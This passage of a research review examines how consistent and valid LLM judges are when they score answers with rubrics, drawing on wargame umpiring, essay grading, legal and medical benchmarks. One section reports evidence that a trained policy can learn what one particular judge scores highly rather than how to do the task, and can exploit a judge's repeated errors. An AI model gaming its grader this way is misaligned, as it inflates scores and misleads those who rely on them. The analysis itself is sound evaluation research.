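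Such changes matter more when a conclusion depends on fewer rulings. One of the exercise's published findings, that a new generation of AI agents takes up its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings. It held in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and every single judge that Epstein re-ran gave a different count the second time. Another finding, that the players adopt a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every umpire's first run, and only one re-run lowered the count, to eight.

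Contrary to Epstein's expectation, the panel's internal disagreement did not reveal which rulings were fragile. The spread between the most and least generous members had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's. The members could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Epstein did not re-run the panel, so the experiment doesn't show whether four free judges are more consistent than one.

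### How much does the experiment prove?

The direction of the main result was predictable because, as Epstein acknowledges before giving any results, a judge that starts from a given number has less room to vary than one that starts from nothing. The experiment adds a measurement of the size of the effect for two models and one exercise.

Meckel built his tables from the statistics of recent wars, but Epstein's rulebook uses the player's own estimate of the odds. A player who claims a 95% chance gets a difficulty of 2. The semi-rigid judges therefore stayed consistently close to a number that came from the player they were judging.

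No human experts ruled on the same actions, so nobody knows which rulings were right. The players claimed an average chance of 58.5%, the rulebook's modifiers raised it to 74.3%, and the model judges gave between 67% and 77%. Every umpire gave higher chances than the players claimed, which could be leniency or good judgment. Epstein runs the consultancy that designed the exercise and could gain from wider use of these methods, so an independent replication would be valuable.

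The judges also did not grade AI work against a rubric. Epstein calls the application to ordinary grading an argument rather than a result, and proposes that evaluations publish how often their judgments change on a re-run. Some researchers have measured these rates, and their figures fit the same pattern. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges repeatedly picked which of two answers was better on 29 tasks, and about 14% of their choices changed on a re-run. Many questions had no changes, while GPT-4.1-mini reached a rate of 56% on one reasoning task.

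Narrow yes-or-no criteria give much more consistent results. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers five times each, on a total of 510 criteria. It gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the criteria, or all but about four. The gap between this figure and the 14% can't be attributed to rubrics alone, because the tasks and judges also differed. Small factual questions may be easier to answer consistently.

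The quality of the criteria also affects consistency. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 graded code changes five times on criteria that other models had written. Its verdicts differed across the five gradings on 2% of the criteria from Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those from Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model.

Narrow criteria may do less to make different judges agree than to make one judge consistent with itself. In *SWE Atlas*, three judge models agreed substantially with one another across 1,306 verdicts, but Opus 4.5 agreed almost perfectly with its own repeated verdicts (kappa 0.98). Some of that consistency therefore probably comes from the individual judge, and another judge may apply the same criterion just as consistently but reach a different answer.

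### Where the comparison with an umpire breaks down

A wargame umpire and a model judge both work without an answer key, and someone must decide how far each may depart from written rules. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist whom Epstein cites, calls the umpire the dominant player because whoever decides how moves turn out controls what everyone else sees. A model judge has similar power over a policy in training.

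Consistency matters more for a benchmark than it did for officers who wanted a believable battle. Prussian umpires were mainly teaching, so even a doubtful ruling could be useful. A benchmark exists to produce the score, and it has to hold different systems to the same standard.

A bad ruling in a wargame also affected every later move, whereas a benchmark's judge usually grades each answer separately, and its random errors partly cancel out. Training is closer to the wargame in this respect, because scores influence the model's later answers. Epstein's scripted players could not respond to rulings, so the experiment does not test this difference.

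The judges also had less information than a good umpire. Verdy's umpire had seen battles and knew what both sides were doing. Epstein's judges received a summary of the scenario, the action and its arguments, the player's resources and their own earlier rulings. More information might have made them more consistent, but the lack of it wouldn't explain the gap between free and semi-rigid ruling, since both kinds of judge received the same material.

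One Prussian argument for rules is weaker for model judges. The army needed many umpires of uneven ability, and tables made their rulings more alike. A developer can have one model grade every answer, which removes differences between umpires without a rulebook. But nothing then offsets that model's bias, whereas the harsh and lenient umpires among a hundred officers partly balance each other.

Finally, an officer might play a few games a year under the same umpire, while a policy can submit thousands of answers to one judge and change after each batch. The policy may learn what scores well with that judge as well as how to do the task. Rao and Callison-Burch tested for this by training a model on rubric scores from Gemini 3 Flash. On 81 test prompts, the model's average score rose by 0.039 when Gemini graded the answers but by only 0.023 when GPT-5.4-mini did.

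The difference in gains is weak evidence that the model had learned to write answers that one particular judge scores highly. The trained model scored 0.795 with both judges, and the gains differed because GPT-5.4-mini gave the untrained model a higher score than the other judge did. GPT-5.4-mini also graded newly written answers, so chance may explain some of the difference.

A consistent judge can also both help and harm training. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge's repeated verdicts matched 98.3% of the time, so it added little noise to the reward. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* suggests that such consistency leaves fewer opportunities for gaming. But if a judge makes the same mistake every time, the policy can learn the behavior that the mistake rewards.

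### The same rubric with harsh and lenient judges

Exam boards have long known that two markers can rank essays similarly while one gives much lower marks. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 model judges for this and other faults of human markers. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The ENEM rubric scores five competencies at up to 200 points each, for a total of up to 1,000. All but one of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP collection, in which two trained people had marked each essay. Every judge scored each essay at least three times. The audit took 110,571 requests and cost about $460.

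Llama 3.3 70B scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human scores on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. These were the most lenient and the harshest judges, 219 points apart on the same essays and rubric. Their correlations with the human scores were nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, and all 12 judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity because it stays the same when a judge takes 200 points off every essay.

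On the English essays, the two trained human markers' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the model judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally spread out more than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which allow for this. The judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human markers.

These judges would have done well in a test like Epstein's. Nine of the 12 met Sunkavalli's standard for repeatability with a single score, and the other three needed two. Differences in severity between judges accounted for 16.7% of the variation in the Portuguese scores, and differences between a judge's own repeated scores for 7.8%. Averaging several scores from one judge reduces only the variation between its own scores.

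Severity matters most when a score decides an outcome. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. After Sunkavalli corrected the model's severity using 100 essays with human scores, these wrongful failures fell to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. A fixed correction can't remove a judge's disagreements with human scorers about particular essays.

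New versions of a model can also change the marks. The audit covered five version changes, and each shifted severity by more than chance would explain.

| Change of judge | Average shift on the 1,000-point scale |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its average mark would fall by 133 points even with no change in its students' writing. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually reveal four of the five shifts, but detecting the small Opus shift would take about 100 essays. Developers can't always keep the old version; Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

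The wording and structure of the rubric changed severity too. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed the judges' order from harshest to most lenient (Kendall's tau of 0.89), but rewording the English one changed it more (0.56). Sunkavalli also had the judges give one overall Portuguese score instead of five separate ones. This made some judges harsher and others more lenient, with shifts of up to 0.79 standard deviations in one direction and 0.41 in the other, and neither method was harsher in general.

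The results on the halo effect are less settled. The first analysis suggested that model judges had at least as much halo as trained people, but it compared them on different essays and with different rubrics. When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same English essays, no model judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human markers. Sunkavalli treats the question as open. Scoring each competency in a separate request roughly halved the halo in six cheaper judges.

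In the audit, the judges had to answer in at most 100 tokens, which left no room to reason before scoring, and newer models may differ less. The source of the Portuguese human scores is poorly documented, which affects how harsh each judge appears compared with people, but not the 219-point difference between the judges.

### Turning the scale upside down

Whether 5 means "excellent" or "very poor" shouldn't affect a judge that follows the written descriptions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, checked this with seven judges on five benchmarks. Each judge scored every answer twice on the normal scale and once on a reversed scale where 1 was best. The researchers then converted the reversed scores back, so that on a five-point scale

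converted score = 6 − reversed score

A judge that follows the descriptions should agree with itself about as often across the two scales as on the normal scale alone. Results for two judges on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, show why both agreement rates are needed.

| Judge | Agreement, normal scale twice | Agreement, normal and reversed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
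| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |

GPT-5.4 and Gemma have nearly equal agreement between the normal and reversed scales, but for different reasons. GPT-5.4 was already less consistent on the normal scale, and reversing the numbers made little further difference. Gemma almost always repeated its judgments on the normal scale but was less consistent when the numbers were reversed, so it relied more on the numbering than GPT-5.4 did. Reversing the numbers lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them. Gemma's largest drop, from 96% to 62%, came on a ten-point scale.

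Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini on part of SummEval to test whether an unusual scale was causing careless errors. Such errors should have made the reversed scores vary a lot from run to run. The model's scores agreed across runs 87% of the time on the reversed scale and 90% on the normal one, but only 65% of the time between the two scales. This suggests that careless errors don't explain the difference, although it doesn't show which set of scores was better.

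On SummEval, six of the seven judges changed most on coherence or relevance and least on whether the summary matched its source. The researchers suggest that judges are steadier when they have a text to check against. They note exceptions such as safety, which was among the most affected capabilities on another benchmark even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

One possible remedy, averaging a normal and a reversed score, usually improved agreement with human ratings or benchmark labels slightly. Much of that benefit may come from having a second score. In 20 comparisons using four open models, the mixed average never clearly beat both the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed ones. The study covers only numbered scales, so a rubric of yes-or-no criteria may avoid the problem.

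### Criteria that affect each other

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that when a judge handles several yes-or-no criteria at once, its verdict on one often changes with the others on the list. In principle, the verdict on whether an answer recommends a blood test should not depend on whether the list also includes a criterion about explaining a drug's side effects.

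The researchers had open models grade 500 HealthBench conversations on up to ten criteria each, first one criterion at a time and then all together. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of the criteria, but all its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. These figures are consistent, since ten independent verdicts that each match 89% of the time would all match about 30% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts all matched in only 8% of conversations.

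Random variation doesn't explain this, because every judge agreed with itself at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a request with a different random seed. A developer who tested the judge only by running the same list twice would have found almost nothing wrong.

Other changes to the list had similar effects on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4. Shuffling the criteria left all of Qwen3-14B's scores unchanged for only 26% of the answers. Adding criteria from unrelated questions left all of Qwen3-32B's scores unchanged for 20%. Qwen3-32B's scores also moved further from its one-at-a-time scores as the list grew, differing by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight.

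In one example, a model had to fill in a missing term about business ethics and gave a plausible answer without a citation. When Qwen3-14B scored only the answer's factual support, it gave 3 out of 5 and wrote that the idea was accurate but the answer cited no source. When it also had to score comprehension and readability, it lowered factual support to 2, wrote that the answer gave no factual evidence at all, and raised comprehension from 3 to 4.

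These results support sending each criterion in a separate request, as Rao and Callison-Burch's software does, over the cheaper single request that Malaquias Junior and colleagues used for *Prosa*. They don't show that separate verdicts are more accurate. Measured against GPT-4.1's verdicts, Qwen3-32B was slightly more accurate when it judged HealthBench criteria separately, but Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were more accurate when they judged them together.

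Training can reduce the interference. The researchers trained each model to reason about each criterion on a list as it would if it saw that criterion alone. After training, Qwen3-8B kept every score unchanged for 59% of ResearchQA answers, up from 22%. The same training didn't help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. All the judges in the study were fairly small open models, so the effect may be weaker in the large models that developers often use.

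### Can the wording of a criterion predict the verdict?

A judge could also be consistent because its verdicts depend too little on the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdict from the text of a HealthBench criterion, without the conversation or the answer. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, had graded answers from four models on about 43,000 criteria. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model wrote the answers, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

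This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers. Some criteria, such as one that demands an exact drug dose, are so hard to meet that even a perfect judge would fail most answers on them. A classifier could learn to recognize these criteria and predict the verdicts quite well. Bagaria and colleagues therefore tested the judge more directly.

A model other than the judge wrote two answers to the same question, one that met a criterion and one that broke it. Over 493 pairs, the judge passed the good answer and failed the bad one only 37.7% of the time. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44% of pairs and got them the wrong way round in 18%. A judge that tossed a coin for each answer would get 25% of pairs right and 25% the wrong way round, so this judge did only a little better than chance.

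The researchers then kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. This test probably makes the judge look worse than it is, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. If one version requires the answer to recommend a scan and the other requires it to advise against one, an answer that never mentions scans meets neither. In 82% of the Gemma cases, the judge ruled that the answer met neither version.

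The first test is harder to dismiss, although the small model that wrote the paired answers may have written some of them badly. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is also small and old. But the result resembles Chen and colleagues' finding that judges mostly kept their verdicts after a scientific claim was changed.

Clearer criteria can reduce disagreement between judges, but the judges may then agree on a reading that people would reject. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that rewriting the disputed parts of a rubric made model judges agree more with one another but not with humans.

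## Do rubrics bring a model judge closer to expert opinion?

A rubric tends to bring a model judge closer to experts when it spells out what they expect from an answer to the particular question. Wording the criteria more clearly or splitting them more finely has helped less reliably. In one large comparison, lawyers who chose between pairs of answers without a rubric came much closer to the intended ranking than lawyers who filled one in, although much of their advantage may have come from preferring longer answers. Experts also disagree with one another often enough to limit how closely any judge can match them.

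### Clearer criteria, but no closer to the experts

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim used a panel of five current judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The judges first applied each clause of a rubric to a small set of answers. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most, sometimes adding examples of answers that passed and failed. It never saw any human scores. As a control, Opus rewrote an equal number of other, randomly chosen clauses.

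| Benchmark | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR (conversations) | +0.027 | +0.005 |

The middle column uses Krippendorff's alpha. The last column uses a different measure for each benchmark, so its rows aren't comparable. Only the SummEval rise in alpha, from 0.577 to 0.646, met the standard the researchers set in advance. Rewriting randomly chosen clauses left alpha at 0.572, so the rise came from working on the disputed ones. Agreement with the experts who rated the summaries did not detectably change, with a margin of error from −0.037 to +0.021.

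The HealthBench result is weaker evidence because Opus rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the test items. Using Opus as the editor may also have favoured consensus, since it belongs to the same family as three of the judges.

The rubrics with random edits came closer to human opinion than the ones with targeted edits on all three benchmarks. The differences were small, between 0.007 and 0.022, and could be due to chance. But if disputed clauses were the main reason judges disagreed with experts, the targeted edits should have done better.

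### How can agreement rise without validity?

The editor knew where the judges disagreed, but not which of them read the clause the way the experts did. Suppose a rubric asks whether a summary is "coherent". Three of the five judges, like the experts, take this to mean that each sentence follows from the one before. The other two take it to mean that the summary keeps the article's order. If the editor writes the second meaning into the rubric, all five judges will agree, but their majority verdict, which used to match the experts', no longer will.

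Model judges may also share a preference before anyone changes the rubric. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters on two benchmarks in Indian languages. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as the human raters did, but they agreed with the raters only 58% to 66% as much as the raters agreed with one another. Most of that gap closed on the one rubric with a verifiable answer. Combining the judges into panels didn't help, because the panels converged on the judges' shared preference.

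Some shared errors are more mundane. Under one HealthBench criterion, an answer fails if it asks the user follow-up questions. Before the main experiment, Han and Kim tested this criterion on an invented answer made up entirely of such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's output correctly explained that the answer failed but recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the answer, so the two judges agreed on the wrong result.

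Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find vague clauses, and a small set of human scores to decide what those clauses should mean. This loses the advantage of needing no experts, but experts would only have to review the disputed clauses.

### Lawyers with and without a rubric

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise choice on 30 tasks typical of large US law firms. One task was to draft counterarguments to a summary judgment brief, and another was to explain to a client what a merger agreement forbids before closing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels, following instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis.

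The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. On each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level, using a rubric written by legal experts, or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

| Measure | Rubric | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
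| Single comparisons that matched the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The rank correlation comes from pooling all the lawyers' judgments on a task. For rubrics, the researchers averaged the scores at each level. For pairwise choices, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level a strength θ such that

probability that level A beats level B = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

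and then ranked the levels by strength.

Pooling lawyers' choices makes a modest advantage in accuracy much larger. Each pair of levels on a task received about 17 choices. If lawyers are right 66.9% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. If they are right 54.2% of the time, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. The correlation of 0.908 comes from pooled choices, so it overstates how well a single lawyer could rank the answers. Individual choices went against the intended order a third of the time.

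The rubrics separated the levels poorly because answers from different levels usually earned the same points on a given criterion. About three quarters of the researchers' single-criterion comparisons were ties. Excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

Each task required three judgments under either method, so the timings are comparable in that respect. But Yang and colleagues warn that part of the time saved may have come from lawyers using shortcuts, such as choosing the longer answer.

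The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience matched the intended order least often, in 55.7% of their pairwise choices and 50.6% of their rubric comparisons. With so few lawyers, this may be chance. It may also mean that the three levels don't capture what very experienced lawyers value.

### Model judges on the same legal answers

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight model judges, and pairwise choice beat the rubric for every one. These are the shares of comparisons in which each of four judges matched the intended order.

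| Judge | Rubric | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.7% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.6% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5% | 89.0% |

All four did worse than guessing when they used the rubric. GPT-5.4's scores show how this can happen. The average points it gave for strengths rose with each level, but so did its deductions for faults.

| Intended level | Points earned | Points deducted | Net score |
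|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

When the researchers ignored the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Its verdicts on the positive criteria had put many of the answers in the right order, but the deductions cancelled this out in the weighted sum. Longer answers give a judge more places to find fault, which may explain the extra deductions. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores, so deductions don't explain their rubric results.

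The Claude judges matched the intended order much more often than the lawyers did, but this doesn't show that they judged the answers better. A Claude model wrote the answers, so the judges may have applied the same standard of "excellent" as the model that wrote them.

A more direct test compares the models' rankings of the levels with the lawyers'. Both models came closer to the lawyers when models and lawyers chose between pairs than when they all used the rubric. GPT-5.4's rankings had a mean correlation with the lawyers' of 0.375 for pairwise choice and 0.200 for the rubric, and GPT-5.4-mini's figures were 0.611 and 0.242. The rubric correlations are low partly because the lawyers' own rubric scores barely separated the levels, so the models had little to match.

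### How much of the advantage was length?

The answer meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' pairs, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again with the rewritten answers. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

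The researchers split the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. If reversing the lengths reverses L and leaves Q alone, then in percentage points

before = 50 + Q + L

after = 50 + Q − L

which gives L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 and Q = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0. About two thirds of the 20.3-point advantage over guessing therefore went with length. With lengths balanced, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer about 57% of the time.

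That is a little above the 54.2% from rubric scoring, but the two figures come from different sets of comparisons, and nobody scored the lengthened answers with the rubric. The effect of length was not necessarily a bias, because a longer memo may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten answers may have become better as well as longer.

The levels were also artificial because all six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real memo can be precise but shallow. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge answers with mixed qualities. It matched the intended order in 58% of pairwise choices and 45% of rubric comparisons, a gap similar to the one for neighbouring levels in the main experiment. Lawyers didn't judge these answers.

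*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, adds that real answers differ in which issues they discuss, and that rubrics catch these differences well. One model writing about the same documents will probably raise many of the same issues each time, even when told to be mediocre. That would help explain why so many criteria produced ties.

### Was it the comparison or the lack of a rubric?

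Pairwise choice differed from rubric scoring in two ways. The lawyers gave one overall verdict, and they saw two answers side by side, which may make it easier to notice what one of them leaves out. Yang and colleagues didn't test holistic scores for single answers or pairwise choices with a rubric, so their results can't show that holistic judgment caused the improvement.

Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) tested both missing combinations with a model judge in *Grading Machines*. According to Nagl's summary, GPT-5 graded 205 student answers from four US law school exams.

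| | One answer at a time | Two answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | Cope and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
| Rubric | Cope and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Cope and colleagues |

The model's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. On these exams, the improvement came from the rubric's information about the question. Comparing answers in pairs with the rubric did no better than scoring them one at a time, and neither did scoring each element separately.

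The setting favoured the rubric because the professor who set the standard also supplied the grades. The professor's rubric gives a model the professor's own priorities, which may differ from those of the profession. The legal rubrics that Yang and colleagues used came from other experts, and nobody had checked them against graded answers.

### When does a task-specific rubric help?

Rubrics also improved agreement with human graders on other legal exams, though not for every model. Nagl reports that giving GPT-5 both a sample solution and the grading scheme raised its agreement with human graders, measured by weighted kappa, from 0.31 to 0.60 on German criminal law exams and from 0.58 to 0.91 on public law exams. The scheme helped more than the sample solution. But the same additions lowered agreement for GPT-5.1, a newer model, so a developer can't assume that a rubric that helps one judge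 will help its successor.

Grading schemes can also make experts more consistent. In a German mock exam graded on an 18-point scale, different correctors' grades spanned 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one. A rubric may therefore bring a model judge closer to expert opinion partly by making the experts' own grades more consistent.

Even a detailed rubric can miss what an expert considers decisive. In a Polish qualifying exam for a procurement appeals board, a model judge given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The committee had scored them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

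Generic criteria give the judge less information about the task. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score one-sentence interpretations of remarks by mathematics teachers. The judge used stock measures such as "faithfulness" and "correctness", while four trained people rated 60 of the interpretations for accuracy, nuance and coherence. The judge's average scores for the five models that wrote the interpretations broadly followed the human averages, but its scores diverged from the human ones on individual remarks, especially when the meaning wasn't literal. Some of that gap probably arose because the judge and the people used different criteria, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model.

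### Splitting an overall score into parts

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested whether breaking a holistic rubric into criteria brings model judges closer to people, using student essays and a set of responses to written instructions. Three experts had given each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it followed each part of the instruction. Two model judges did the same, and the researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how well the judges agreed with the experts.

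| What the judge did | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave one overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Judged each criterion in a separate request | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Judged all criteria in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |

The fall to about 0.17 is the clearest result, because the last two rows use the same criteria. When the judges received all the questions together, they leaned heavily towards "yes". The difference between the first two rows is harder to interpret because one compares overall scores and the other compares yes-or-no verdicts, which produce many more ties, and ties affect tau.

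Results on the essays were mixed. On one essay question, GPT-4o's tau was 0.437 for the overall grade and higher for four of the five separate criteria. On another, it was 0.695 for the overall grade and lower for the separate criteria, between 0.627 and 0.673. Huynh and colleagues think the original rubrics explain the difference. The first required the judge to weigh many things in one decision, so splitting it made the job easier, while the second was already simple.

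Adding sample essays and background usually helped. For word choice on the first essay question, GPT-4o's tau rose from 0.439 with all criteria in one request to 0.554 with a separate request for each criterion, three sample essays and more background. The samples didn't always help Llama, whose tau on the same criterion fell from 0.547 with separate requests alone to 0.507 with the samples and background added.

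On the instruction-following task, the experts' overall scores also agreed with the scores calculated from their own yes-or-no answers at a tau of only 0.534. The formula counted every criterion equally, but the experts evidently gave some criteria more weight than others. A judge could therefore match the experts on every criterion and still rank the responses differently.

Both judges date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with current ones. Newer studies cover parts of it:

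- Han and Kim had their five judges read each SummEval rubric as a list of parts while still giving one score. Agreement with experts went from 0.501 to 0.480, which is within the margin of error.
- Cope and colleagues, as described above, found no benefit from scoring each element separately with GPT-5.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* still uses a separate request for each criterion in its main tests, to avoid halo effects.
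- *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested models on students' written answers in economics and medical education. Replacing one human rater with a model didn't lower the group's agreement on 91 of 103 criteria.

The last result is encouraging for narrow criteria, but it doesn't show that they work better than an overall grade, because neither the people nor the models gave one. Their totals were sums of the criterion scores. The researchers still recommend that a person review the results.

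These newer results support Huynh and colleagues' caution about splitting a rubric for its own sake. They don't settle whether current judges still need a separate request for each criterion. The small open models in the previous section sometimes matched the reference verdicts better when they judged all the criteria together. Whether splitting suits factual claims better than other kinds of quality is a separate question.

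### How often do physicians disagree?

A model judge can match expert opinion only to the extent that experts agree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed the physician grades that OpenAI published with the benchmark. The grades cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and nearly all cases had exactly two graders. The physicians only had to decide whether the answer met the criterion, yet they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

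Agreement was 77.5%, but Cohen's kappa is only about 0.36. Because 77% of all the verdicts were "met", chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%.

Even a perfect judge would contradict one of the two physicians whenever they disagreed with each other. Because they disagreed in 22.5% of cases, its average agreement with individual physicians could not exceed about 89% (100% minus half of 22.5%). That is well above the physicians' 77.5% agreement with each other, so a judge can in principle agree with experts more than they agree among themselves.

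A model judge can more easily agree with humans better than they agree with each other when researchers compare it with a consensus, which smooths out individual quirks. On one measure in *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, a model judge's weighted kappa with the human consensus was 0.720, compared with 0.567 between two humans. This doesn't show that the judge was better than a person, because nobody compared a single person with the consensus in the same way.

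A consensus can also leave out a reasonable minority view. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam answers in which three examiners read the same answer differently because the grading rules didn't cover the point. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores that matched or nearly matched the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible.

On HealthBench, model judges are close to individual physicians. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, compares models and physicians directly on 52 of the English conversations. Its model judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other.

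Two graders who agree on most of a rubric's criteria can still give the same answer quite different scores. For the Japanese version, two physicians also applied the same rubrics to 78 cases. They agreed on about three quarters of the criteria, but their final scores for a case differed by an average of 0.235, where 1 is full marks. That difference is larger than many of the gaps between models that a benchmark is meant to detect, although averaging over hundreds of cases removes much of it.

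How much physicians disagree can depend on which model wrote the answers. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians graded answers to 250 Chinese medical cases. Their agreement was low (macro F1 below 0.6) in about 6% of cases for the three least disputed models, but in over 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. A judge's agreement with physicians on one model's answers may therefore be a poor guide to its agreement on another's.

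Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of the disagreement among the physicians. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. They treat the remaining 81.8% as noise in physicians' judgments of particular cases, but some of that reflects real differences between good and bad answers. The rate of split verdicts suggests that disagreement over the same answer makes up about 60% of the total variation.

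Missing information was one of the few identified causes of disagreement among the physicians. They split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where medicine had no settled answer, they split on only 13.4%, perhaps because they could agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty.

Even this explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and which criterion was being graded explained 4% to 7%. Most of the disagreement would therefore probably remain even if the criteria were better written. Some physicians may also disagree with their own earlier verdicts, but nobody has tested this by asking them to grade the same answer twice.

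## When does judging an answer part by part work, and when does it fail?

Judging an answer part by part works when the list of parts covers what the score is meant to measure, and when good marks on minor parts can't make up for failing a major one. Either condition can fail without the other. A judge can check every claim in an answer correctly and still miss what the answer leaves out. It can also rule correctly on every criterion in a rubric and still give a dangerous reply a high score, because the formula lets points for minor criteria outweigh the danger.

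### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four ways of checking an answer against a reference text. The judge had to call the answer supported, partially supported or unsupported. An answer that was correct but incomplete counted as partially supported. The designs differed in what the judge listed before it decided:

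- the claims in the answer, checking each against the reference
- the claims in the reference, checking whether the answer covered each
- both sets of claims
- no claims, only an overall view of correctness, completeness and unsupported detail

Every design used a single request, and the judge, not a formula, always chose the final label. The comparison therefore tests only the effect of splitting the judgment into parts.

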